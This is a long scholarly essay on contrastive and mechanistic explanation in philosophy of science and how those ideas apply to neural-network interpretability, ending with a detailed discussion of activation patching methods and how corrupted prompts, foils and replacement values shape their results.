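
Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick objected to contrastivism that someone might ask why a sample of copper burned green without having any other colour in mind. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is simply "not green". Critics call this reply ad hoc, because "green or not green" is true of everything and so rules nothing out. Michael Strevens also objects that explaining "P rather than not-P" requires explaining why not-P did not occur, whereas explaining P does not. This objection seems weaker, since not-P not occurring is just P occurring.

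According to Shan, Gijsbers has since argued that the two sides disagree only about words. On this view, a contrastive explanation is part of a full explanation, which would cover every possible contrast, but every explanation we actually have is partial. Shan replies that, if so, it is unclear what use the distinction still has. But both sides can accept that an explanation short enough to read answers some contrastive questions about an outcome and leaves others open.

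### What a foil adds to an intervention

Woodward's conditions already contrast two values of the cause, x and x′, and two values of the effect, y and y′. *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”* (2022) puts this kind of contrast at the core of explanation. For example, a friend bought a house because she had the money, and she would not have bought it if she had been poor.

Philosophers have built such contrasts into causation in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes one view, inspired by van Fraassen, on which c causes e rather than e\*, and another, based on Hitchcock's work, on which c rather than c\* causes e. Jonathan Schaffer includes a contrast for both the cause and the effect. In the formula Weber and De Bal quote, c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*, where C\* and E\* are sets of alternative events. This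 helps with Franklin-Hall's objection about the pigeon. The pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet rather than cyan, not because it was scarlet rather than crimson. We have to choose the alternatives, but we don't have to decide whether the cause was the target's being scarlet or its being red.

Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, argues that one account can cover both emphasis in causal statements and contrasts in why-questions. He uses a probabilistic theory of causation and the relation of *screening off*. One factor screens off another when, given the first, the second makes no difference to the probability of the outcome. Screening off is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

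Gijsbers likewise holds that a complete explanation has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D", and uses this to explain why irrelevant details sometimes spoil an explanation. "This salt dissolved because it is hexed salt" is a bad explanation if it suggests a contrast with ordinary salt, which dissolves too. But if a sorcerer's apprentice reaches for a jar of silicon dioxide, picks up the hexed salt by mistake, and asks why the lump is dissolving, "Because it is hexed salt" is a good answer, since the contrast is with silicon dioxide.

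Interventionist explanations already involve contrasts, so an incompatible foil adds nothing when the effect has only two values, such as an alarm that sounds or stays silent. A language model's output, however, has as many possible values as there are tokens in its vocabulary. In that case the foil specifies which alternative value y′ matters, and so which interventions are relevant to the question.

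According to Lipton, a foil also makes it clearer what we are asking about the past. When we ask what made the difference to an outcome, we are partly asking how things would have been earlier if the outcome had been different, which is hopelessly vague without a foil. If Johnson had lost the race, he might have trained less, or another runner might have run faster. A foil can *focus* the question, for instance on a race that Johnson lost to Christie. A compatible foil can also *fix* part of the past. Comparing India this year with India in other years holds the lack of food reserves constant, while comparing it with other countries in drought holds the drought constant. The comparison fixes every similarity between the two cases, including those that nobody has noticed.

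A contrastive explanation can be more useful than a complete one. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full derivation of the smoke from laws and circumstances. Many of the causes in the derivation also help the car run normally, so removing one might just stop the engine. If he asks instead why the car is smoking rather than running normally, the answer will probably point to the part that needs repair.

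### Two formal definitions

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, built Lipton's condition into causal models by extending Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of explanation. Miller's answer to "why P rather than Q?" rests on a pair of settings of the same variables, X = x and X = x′, that meets five conditions:

1. X = x is at least part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q is false.
3. Under some intervention, X = x′ would be at least part of a cause of Q.
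4. Each variable in X has a different value in x and in x′.
5. X is as large as possible, so that the answer includes every such difference.

Suppose a lender's program approves a loan if the applicant earns at least 900 and has no missed payments. An applicant with no missed payments who earns 800 is refused. The program refused the loan rather than approving it because the applicant's income was 800 rather than 900. This explanation leaves out the clean payment record, which would be among the causes of an approval but played no part in the refusal.

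Miller treats compatible foils separately. A *counterfactual* question asks why P happened instead of a hypothetical Q. A *bi-factual* question asks why P happened here while Q happened in another situation. For bi-factual questions, the second cause comes from that other situation instead of from an intervention.

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, use logic instead of causal models. They start with two cases, S and S′. S has property φ but not ψ, and S′ has ψ but not φ. The explanation consists of three formulas: θ, which is specific to the first case, θ′, which is specific to the second, and χ, which describes what they share. Writing ⊨ for "logically guarantees", the formulas must satisfy

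S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ and S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ.

The three formulas together must be as short as possible, and if several answers tie, the one with the longest χ is chosen. For example, take three yes-or-no features, p, q and r. Let φ mean that exactly two of them are true and ψ that exactly one is. In the first case p and q are true and r is false, and in the second only p is true. The solution is θ = q, θ′ = not q, and χ = "p and not r". The difference is q, but its effect depends on the shared background. If r were true in both cases, the first would have three true features and the second would have two.

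For questions about a single case, Geibinger and colleagues leave out S′ and let the search find a suitable alternative. Like Lipton, they allow φ and ψ to be compatible, but unlike him, they require θ and χ together to guarantee the outcome. Smith's syphilis satisfies Lipton's condition but doesn't guarantee paresis, since very few people with syphilis develop it. The stricter requirement suits a classifier because its inputs determine its output. However, logical guarantees have no causal direction, so the direction has to come from the choice of features allowed in the answer. Finding the shortest answer is also hard. For propositional logic, Geibinger and colleagues prove that their basic problem belongs to a class that computer scientists generally believe to be harder than the NP-complete problems.

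### Three tokens and two answers

The last step of a language model shows how much an explanation can depend on the foil. Suppose the final vector in the residual stream is h = (3, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, P, Q and R. Each token has two weights, one for each coordinate of h. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding the results.

| Token | Weights | From the first coordinate | From the second coordinate | Logit |
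|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Q | (2, −1) | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| R | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

P beats Q by 2 entirely because of the second coordinate, since the first adds 6 to both. P's lead of 6 over R comes entirely from the first coordinate. Interventions confirm this. If we change the second coordinate from 1 to −1, the logits become 5, 7 and −1, and Q wins. No change to the first coordinate can put Q ahead of P. If we instead change the first coordinate from 3 to −1, the logits become −1, −3 and 1, and R wins.

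The example also illustrates Lipton's point about focusing. The second coordinate would have been negative if the model had output Q, and the first if it had output R. If we know only that the model would have output something other than P, we can't tell which coordinate would have been negative.

Without a foil, the explanation of a token's score can differ between two models that behave identically. In the original model, the first coordinate contributes 6 of P's logit of 7. If we subtract 2 from every token's first weight, the weights become (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, 1), and the logits become 1, −1 and −5. For any h, this change shifts all three logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Yet the first coordinate now contributes nothing to P's logit. The answers to both contrastive questions are unchanged. This is a good reason to measure logit differences, and contrastive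 attribution methods rely on the same kind of subtraction.

We can still ask, without naming an alternative, why P has a probability of about 88% in both models. Asking this means comparing P with all the alternatives together. Q has about 12% and R only 0.2%, so Q accounts for nearly all of the remaining probability. A small change to the second coordinate shifts the log-odds of P about 55 times as much as an equal change to the first. For small changes, then, "why P?" has almost the same answer as "why P rather than Q?".

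### Guessing an unstated foil

People who ask why something happened rarely name the foil, so whoever answers has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people guess. They wrote 15 short stories, three versions each of five scenarios, and divided 200 people into four groups. One group read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the questioner had in mind. The other three groups chose among the corresponding events. One group picked what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another picked what was closest to what happened, and the last picked what could have happened instead.

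The last of these, which Besch and Gerstenberg call *hindsight expectation*, best predicted the foils people chose. The percentage of people choosing each option on this measure correlated at 0.82 with the percentage choosing it as the foil, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. Learning what happened seems to change which alternatives people consider. In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before the outcome, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

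Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, sampling each answer 50 times. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Guessing at random among the three options would match in about 5. In one analysis, hindsight judgements were the best predictor of foil choices for GPT-5.2 and Llama. In a second analysis, which predicted individual choices, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's choices better than assuming that every option was equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models' choices of foil are not reliably connected to their stated expectations, and suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why. But the models had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do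 if they could reason first.

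## Explanation as showing how the parts work together

To find out how smoke sets off a smoke alarm's horn, one has to open the alarm and look at its parts. Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the *new mechanists* have argued that much of science is work of this kind. They based their account on case studies, mostly from twentieth-century biology, in which researchers explain what a cell or a brain does by finding its working parts.

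### What counts as a mechanism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) compares several of the new mechanists' early definitions. Stuart Glennan (1996) defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) defined it as entities and activities that together produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) defined it as a structure that performs a function. Many philosophers now accept Glennan's looser definition (2017), in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition requires neither regularity nor function, so it includes mechanisms that work only once and mechanisms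 that serve no purpose, such as the erosion of a riverbank.

On all these definitions, a mechanism is a mechanism *for* something. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) point out in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that there is no mechanism of a worm, only mechanisms for the things it does. By the same reasoning, there is no mechanism of a language model, though there may be one for making its verbs agree with their subjects.

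The parts also need the right organisation. Taking a smoke alarm apart doesn't change its weight, which is the sum of its parts' weights, but it does stop the alarm from sounding. The parts must also act on one another, which the pieces of a finished jigsaw puzzle don't do, even though they are all in the right places. A part's activity can also have a mechanism of its own. For example, a neuron's firing is one activity in the mechanism of a reflex, and is itself produced by channels that let charged particles in and out of the cell.

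### Causal histories and inner workings

In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation. An *etiological* explanation gives the causal history of a phenomenon, and a *constitutive* explanation shows what goes on inside it. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, use the example of the kidney, which keeps the concentration of blood plasma steady. An etiological explanation of this ability describes how kidneys evolved or how they develop in an embryo, while a constitutive explanation describes how the kidney's filters and tubules work together.

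An etiological explanation can be as short as "Anna's balloon popped because she was heating it with a hair dryer." But that doesn't explain why gases expand when heated. An explanation of that has to mention that the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder. Similarly, the word "keys" in the prompt may explain why a language model output "are" on one occasion, and the history of its training may explain why it can make verbs agree with their subjects, but neither shows how the model gets from a plural subject to a plural verb.

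A constitutive explanation also has to do more than describe the phenomenon in new words. The classic failure is to say that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to cause sleep. Mechanists use the term *phenomenal model* for a description of a system's inputs and outputs that leaves out the causal structure between them. Such a model can be precise and useful, but it can't explain why the system produces those outputs from those inputs.

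### Craver's test for which parts belong

A roundworm has hundreds of neurons, and only some of them help it to back away when something touches its head. The relation between those neurons' activities and the worm's reversal is *constitutive relevance*. In 2007 Craver proposed a test for it, *mutual manipulability*. A part's activity is relevant to what a system does if three conditions hold:

1. The part is inside the system.
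2. Some intervention on the part's activity changes what the system does.
3. Some intervention on what the system does changes the part's activity.

Craver and colleagues use the worm *C. elegans* as their example. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and the connections between them. Two touch-sensitive neurons, ALML and ALMR, turn a tap on the head into an electrical signal. Other neurons pass the signal to motor neurons, which drive the muscles that move the worm backwards. To run the test on the two touch neurons, an experimenter would silence them, tap the worm, and see whether it still reversed. Then, without silencing the neurons, the experimenter would make the worm reverse by tapping it and record whether they fired. A cell in the worm's gut would presumably satisfy only the first condition.

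Two examples show why Craver wanted experiments in both directions. When people perform a mental task, blood flow rises in certain regions of the brain, which satisfies the third condition. But blocking the increase would not stop them performing the task, so Craver concluded that blood flow is not part of the mechanism. Conversely, nobody could complete a word from its first few letters without a heartbeat, but Craver classed the heartbeat as a background condition of that ability, not a component.

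### Changing a whole changes its parts

The third condition requires an intervention that affects the parts only through the whole, and critics argue that no such intervention is possible. When an experimenter taps the worm, ALML's firing is part of the reversal, not an effect of it, and anything that changes the reversal must change some of its parts directly. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, called such interventions "fat-handed", meaning that they alter several relevant variables at once.

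Most mechanists already denied that parts and wholes cause each other. David Lewis had remarked that saying a whole sentence does not cause the saying of its first half. In *Top-Down Causation Without Top-Down Causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) therefore proposed to translate all talk of causes acting across levels into a causal claim about things on one level and a claim about which parts make up which wholes. But the test still relied on interventions that were impossible under Woodward's definition.

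In 2021 Craver and colleagues revised it. They replaced the whole with an input, such as the tap, and an output, such as the backward movement. To be part of the mechanism is then to lie *causally between* the two. An experimenter can show this with three experiments:

- supply the input while blocking the part, and find that the output changes or fails to appear;
- stimulate the part, and find that the output appears;
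- supply the input, and find that the part becomes active and the output follows.

The activity has to match across the experiments, so stimulating a neuron far beyond what a tap could produce would not count. The experiments do not require an impossible intervention, because the input is an ordinary variable that is not made of the parts.

A part that passes the test belongs to the mechanism, but passing is not required. Both kidneys help to regulate the blood, but if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle between the pedals in place, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

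Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, find two faults in the revision. One is that the revised test never excludes anything, because failing it does not rule a part out. Craver could no longer use it to rule out blood flow, or to criticise an explanation for including irrelevant parts. Some philosophers have used the revised test to argue about where the mind ends, and one concluded that a wearable holographic device is part of its user's thinking about protein structures. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the test could never have shown that the device was not part of that thinking.

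The other fault is that "causally between" is ambiguous. If it means only that a causal path runs from the input through the part to the output, two of the three experiments are enough to show this, and the matching requirement has no purpose. If it means that influence passes along the path, all the experiments can succeed even when no influence passes along it. Baumgartner and Casini prove this with a system that amounts to a device with two components, A and B, and three settings. B is on whenever the input is on.

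| Setting | Component A | What turns the output on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always on | A and B together |
| 2 | off unless stimulated | A alone |
| 3 | on when the input is on | B alone |

In setting 1, blocking A stops the output. In setting 2, stimulating A produces it. In setting 3, supplying the input turns on both A and the output. A passes every experiment, but it doesn't carry anything from the input to the output in any setting, because the input affects A only in settings where A doesn't affect the output. To detect this, an experimenter has to stay in one setting, hold B fixed, and check whether changing the input still changes the output.

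On a third reading, "between" also covers standing conditions such as the bracket. But the bracket does not respond to pedalling, so it is hard to see how it lies causally between the pedalling and the movement. This reading would also have to include other standing conditions, such as gravity and air temperature.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that they first published in 2017, which turns the original objection into a definition. If nobody can change a whole without changing its parts, that impossibility may be what distinguishes constitution from causation. On their *No De-Coupling* theory, a part's activity is relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to a set of activities that meets four conditions:

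1. *Parthood*: the activities take place within the region of space and time that the phenomenon occupies.
2. *Coupling*: every cause of the phenomenon also causes a change in at least one activity in the set.
3. *Minimality*: removing any activity from the set would break the coupling.
4. *No de-coupling*: the coupling survives however many further causes of the phenomenon one takes into account.

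Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps in different sets, but the bracket doesn't. No finite series of experiments can prove that the fourth condition holds, so an investigator can only keep looking for a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any of the parts. The theory also assumes that the phenomenon is something more than its parts. Someone who thinks that the worm's reversal is the organised activity of its neurons and muscles will not accept that a tap causes the activity and the reversal as two separate things.

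Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees with Baumgartner and Casini that the 2021 revision turns constitution into a kind of causation, but accepts the result. Şerban examined classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse by which a neuron fires, and concluded that they establish *causal mediation*, in which one thing affects another through a third, and that interpreting them does not also require a relation of constitution. On this view, mechanistic explanations are powerful because scientists have become skilled at studying complex causal structures on many scales.

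Şerban's conclusion would be convenient for research on neural networks. The prompt is the input, a logit difference can serve as the output, and researchers can intervene on everything in between. To show that an attention head is part of a mechanism, they would only need evidence that it transmits influence from the prompt to the output. The weights, however, resemble the bracket. Every activation depends on them, but they don't change in response to a prompt, so on a strict reading they are not between the prompt and the output.

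### How much detail an explanation needs

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver proposed that the variables in an explanatory model of the brain must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the actual mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. Many critics understood this as a demand for as much detail as possible. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) argued that psychological models can explain perfectly well when judged by the norms that apply to models in general. Others objected that abstract models often explain better because they leave details out.

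Kaplan and Craver replied that they meant only that *some* detail is necessary. A model that gives no information about what happens inside a system can't explain constitutively how the system works. This doesn't imply that an explanation must include everything or that a longer one is better. A complete description, as they define it, would contain only the features relevant to the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry, which some of the entry's authors share, that scientists often collect ever finer data because new tools allow it, whether or not the data are relevant.

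Darden's distinction between schemas and sketches is more useful here than a count of details. A *schema* omits details that scientists could fill in. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema because biologists can say what each arrow stands for. A *sketch* has gaps that nobody can fill yet, often hidden by words such as "activates" or "inhibits". "This head passes on the subject's number" could be either, depending on whether the researcher can say how the head finds the subject. Mechanists also distinguish models of how the system actually produces the phenomenon from *how-possibly* models, which describe parts that could produce it and can be wrong even when they are extremely detailed.

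The dispute is smaller than it first appeared, because both sides now want the relevant details and no others. They still need a way to decide which details are relevant. One way is Woodward's conditional irrelevance, which lets an explanation leave out any detail that makes no further difference once the coarser variables are fixed.

### Whether the two accounts compete

Michael Rescorla argued in 2018 that psychology needs interventionism and not mechanism. Rescorla's main example was Bayesian models of perception, in which the visual system estimates what is in front of a person by combining the light that reaches the eye with *priors*, which are expectations about what the world is usually like. Researchers can use such a model to work out, for example, what someone would have seen if the light had been different or if past experience had given them other priors, but the model doesn't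 describe neurons. Rescorla argued that if every explanation had to describe a mechanism, these models would explain nothing, and neither would the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules. Woodward made a similar argument in 2017 about models of memory that leave out most neural detail.

Siegel and Craver reply that Rescorla has misread the mechanists, who require a mechanism only for constitutive explanations. The gas law can help explain why Anna's balloon popped, but not why gases obey the law. Similarly, a Bayesian model can explain why John saw a green circle, but not why his visual system behaves in a Bayesian way. Neuroscientists have begun to look for the mechanism that would explain that behavior. Siegel and Craver add that many mechanists, including Craver, Kaplan and Glennan, already use Woodward's account to say what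 makes a cause relevant.

The reply removes the contradiction for mechanists of this kind, but Salmon did deny that the gas law explains, and Machamer and others explicitly set mechanisms against interventionism. Siegel and Craver also argue that interventionism needs help from mechanists, because an intervention can have a real effect and still reveal nothing about how a system works. For example, a region of the brain might become active when people complete a memory from a partial cue, and removing the region might destroy the ability, while stimulating it might bring back whole memories. The region might still play no part in the mechanism. Its activity could be a by-product of remembering, the surgery could have caused swelling in nearby tissue, and the stimulation could have spread to neighbouring regions.

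Not all of these possibilities count against Woodward. Surgery that impairs memory through swelling elsewhere affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the region, so by Woodward's definition it was not an intervention on the region. The spreading stimulation is a better example of a problem for his account. It may bring back a memory by way of the region, even though the region doesn't do this when people remember normally. To rule this out, an experimenter has to know what the region does in ordinary recall, which is why Craver and colleagues added the matching requirement.

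### Mechanisms in neural networks

Most of this literature is about living things, but Rabiza (2024) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that it applies to neural networks too. Rabiza adopts three steps from Bechtel and other mechanists. Researchers *decompose* a system into parts and operations, *localise* each operation in a part, and, where they can, *recompose* the parts into a working model.

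A 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI included all three. They investigated neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. By tracing the weights back towards the input, they sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families and found that detectors for simple edges feed into detectors for lines, which feed into detectors for curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy this design. The artificial curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did, which is good evidence that the parts they described are enough to detect curves. On its own, this result would show only how a network could detect curves, but the connections they had traced in InceptionV1 link the design to that network.

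Single neurons often make poor parts for an explanation, because many respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes activations as combinations of *features*, few of which are active at a time. From a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model they extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

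If networks are mathematical objects, as Buijsman holds, they may not have mechanisms at all. The encyclopedia's entry excludes relations of mathematical necessity from mechanisms because they hold regardless of the world's causal structure. Networks also rarely have one physical component for each neuron, because computers run them as operations on large arrays of numbers. Rabiza replies that a description of a network can be a mechanism sketch that deliberately omits the hardware, or that a network can be a *functional mechanism*, which consists of parts with particular jobs in a computation, whatever material carries it out. Rabiza admits to assuming, without a full argument, that artificial neurons count as parts because they are abstractions from hardware.

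That assumption seems reasonable for a running network, because a computer physically stores its activations. The parts are then the stored values, and the activities are the operations on them. Glennan's looser definition does not require each part to have its own location.

It is harder to say which groupings of those values are the parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the widespread assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Sparse autoencoders, for example, exhibit *feature splitting*, in which the number and granularity of features depend on the experimenter's choices. Many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists don't look for the one correct level at which to describe an animal. Mechanisms contain further mechanisms,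 and the best level depends on the purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

The comparison with biology supports only part of this conclusion. If a coarse feature for legal language divides neatly into finer ones for contracts and court rulings, the two descriptions nest as organs and cells do. But two decompositions might cut across each other, so that neither's features are made up of the other's. Williams and colleagues also accept cross-cutting models, a position they call *explanatory pluralism*. Being useful for some purpose wouldn't be enough to show that two such models both describe working parts. Each would have to correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on its features.

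Williams and colleagues also think that researchers undervalue behaviour as evidence. Mechanists have always started by describing the phenomenon carefully, and a model's errors in unusual cases can help show which algorithm it uses before anyone looks inside it.

### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use these ideas to define a field. In their view, an explanation of a neural network belongs to *mechanistic interpretability* if it meets four conditions:

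1. It is *model-level*. It explains the network itself and not the larger system around it, which may include tools, prompts written by software, or several models. This excludes attempts to explain a system's performance by reading the reasoning that a model writes out.
2. It is *ontic*. It refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions that merely help people to predict it.
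3. It is *causal-mechanistic*. It traces a continuous chain from cause to effect, so a correlation, a general law or a statement of what something is for does not qualify.
4. It is *falsifiable*, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

The third condition is stricter than most new mechanists would require. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow no unexplained gaps in the chain, which would exclude mechanism sketches, including the kind that Rabiza uses to defend the whole approach. It seems better to treat an unbroken chain as the goal and accept explanations with gaps as partial explanations.

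They call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, someone might propose that the small network used earlier, with h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = 2h, finds the larger of its two inputs, subtracts x₂ and doubles the result. This procedure always gives the right output, but the network doesn't compute it that way. For the input (3, 1), the proposed first step gives 3, while the network's hidden unit holds 2.

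Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network has a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs, but that the best explanation for a particular person depends on the concepts that person already has and how much precision their purpose requires. They agree with Williams and colleagues that researchers will need different explanations for different purposes. The two papers disagree about whether all good explanations approximate the same underlying structure. Decompositions that cut across each other would be evidence against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view.

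They give a historical reason for limiting the field to models, since its methods happened to develop that way, but they concede that systems, not models, act in the world. Craver and colleagues' idea of causal betweenness gives a different boundary. If a chatbot looks something up before it answers, the search engine lies causally between the question and the answer. The mechanism for that answer then includes parts outside the network, which an explanation limited to the network will leave out.

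## Activation patching and the comparisons built into it

To test whether a neuron belongs to the mechanism of a worm's reversal, Craver and colleagues would block it in one experiment and stimulate it in another. Researchers can do much the same to an attention head with *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. The technique is a form of causal mediation analysis and is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

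### Three runs and a fraction

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which uses two prompts and three runs. For subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt could be "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key to the cabinet". The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

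1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the clean prompt and saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher gives it the corrupted prompt again, overwrites one activation with the value saved from the clean run, and lets the remaining steps run as usual.

If the model now ranks "are" above "is", the copied activation was enough to make up for the missing plural. The researcher can repeat the third run for every head, layer and position. According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, researchers normally sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs instead of reporting a single patch.

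To compare patches, researchers usually calculate what fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs each one closes:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The effect is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The effect is negative if the patch pushes the model further towards "is", and above 1 if the model favours "are" more in the patched run than in the clean run.

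Components affect one another, so the effects of separate patches need not add up to the effect of making them together. An effect of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the head is responsible for three quarters of the behavior. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests on the language model GPT-2 XL, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at once had a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of the five separate effects.

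A patch can also score well by disrupting the model's computation. If it left the model with no preference between the two verbs, the logit difference would be 0 and the effect 0.5. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore advises checking the two logits separately, to see whether the correct verb's logit rose or the incorrect verb's fell.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

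Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run is called *denoising*. In *noising*, the researcher instead copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what it disrupts. If noising a head lowers the logit difference from 3 to −1.5, the formula gives 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs remains.

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods can give very different results. In their hypothetical example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

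Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, because the model needs both. Denoising the head doesn't restore the completion, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Denoising the neuron does restore it, because the neuron's saved activation comes from a run in which everything before it was clean. Someone who only used denoising would therefore find the neuron but miss the head. If two components are redundant, so that either is enough without the other, denoising finds both, but noising them one at a time finds neither.

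### Three contrasts in every patch

A logit difference needs a second token, which serves as a foil in the output. Measuring "are" against "is" misses any head that raises the logits of all verbs equally. Measuring "are" against a comma could reveal such a head, as long as its activation differed between the two prompts.

The corrupted prompt is a foil in the input, so patching can only reveal components that respond to what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them picks out components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden, but not ones that respond the same way to any political leader.

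An example from the well-known *indirect object identification* test shows how much this choice matters. The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The table lists some ways to corrupt the prompt, most of them from Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching can trace |
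|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | which name is the answer, and whether it came first or second |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John … John gave | Mary | the position of the answer, but not which name it is |
| Alice and Mary … John gave | none | whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | none | everything the model does with the names |

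A head that tracks only position could matter a lot with the first of these prompts and not at all with the second. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes which letter is correct and one that changes which content is correct.

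The replacement value is the third contrast. Instead of using an activation from another prompt, a researcher can use zero or the activation's average over a dataset. Suppose the clean prompt has a plural subject and a logit difference of 3, and a head adds 5 to the logit difference when the subject is plural, 3 when it is singular and 4 on average. Replacing the head's output with its singular value lowers the logit difference to 1, while using the average lowers it to 2 and using zero lowers it to −2. Only zero makes the model switch to "is", although most of what the head adds does not depend on whether the subject is plural. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they recommend using activations from other prompts in most situations.

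A complete explanation, in Gijsbers's form, is that the model produced "are" rather than "is" because this head had its plural value rather than its singular value. A published result that leaves out any of these choices is hard to interpret.

### How much the choices matter

In 2023 Zhang and Nanda tested the effect of changing these choices. They compared corrupting a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens with corrupting it by replacing those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

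Zhang and Nanda first compared noise with token replacement on factual recall. They repeated an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) had used noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-middle MLP layers. On 145 pairs of prompts, they saw the same clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker one with token replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. For some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

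They also tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues (2023) had already traced much of how the model does this task. Some heads send a signal about which name to ignore, and other heads, *name movers*, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. For any given measure, noise and token replacement identified different sets of heads. With noise, some measures gave a negative score to a head that earlier evidence had shown to be helpful.

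Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention on average to the correct name. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the names, while noise split the attention 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names. Restoring the heads that signal which name to ignore recovered the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda called this tentative evidence, but it is what one would expect if noise had also damaged the name movers' inputs.

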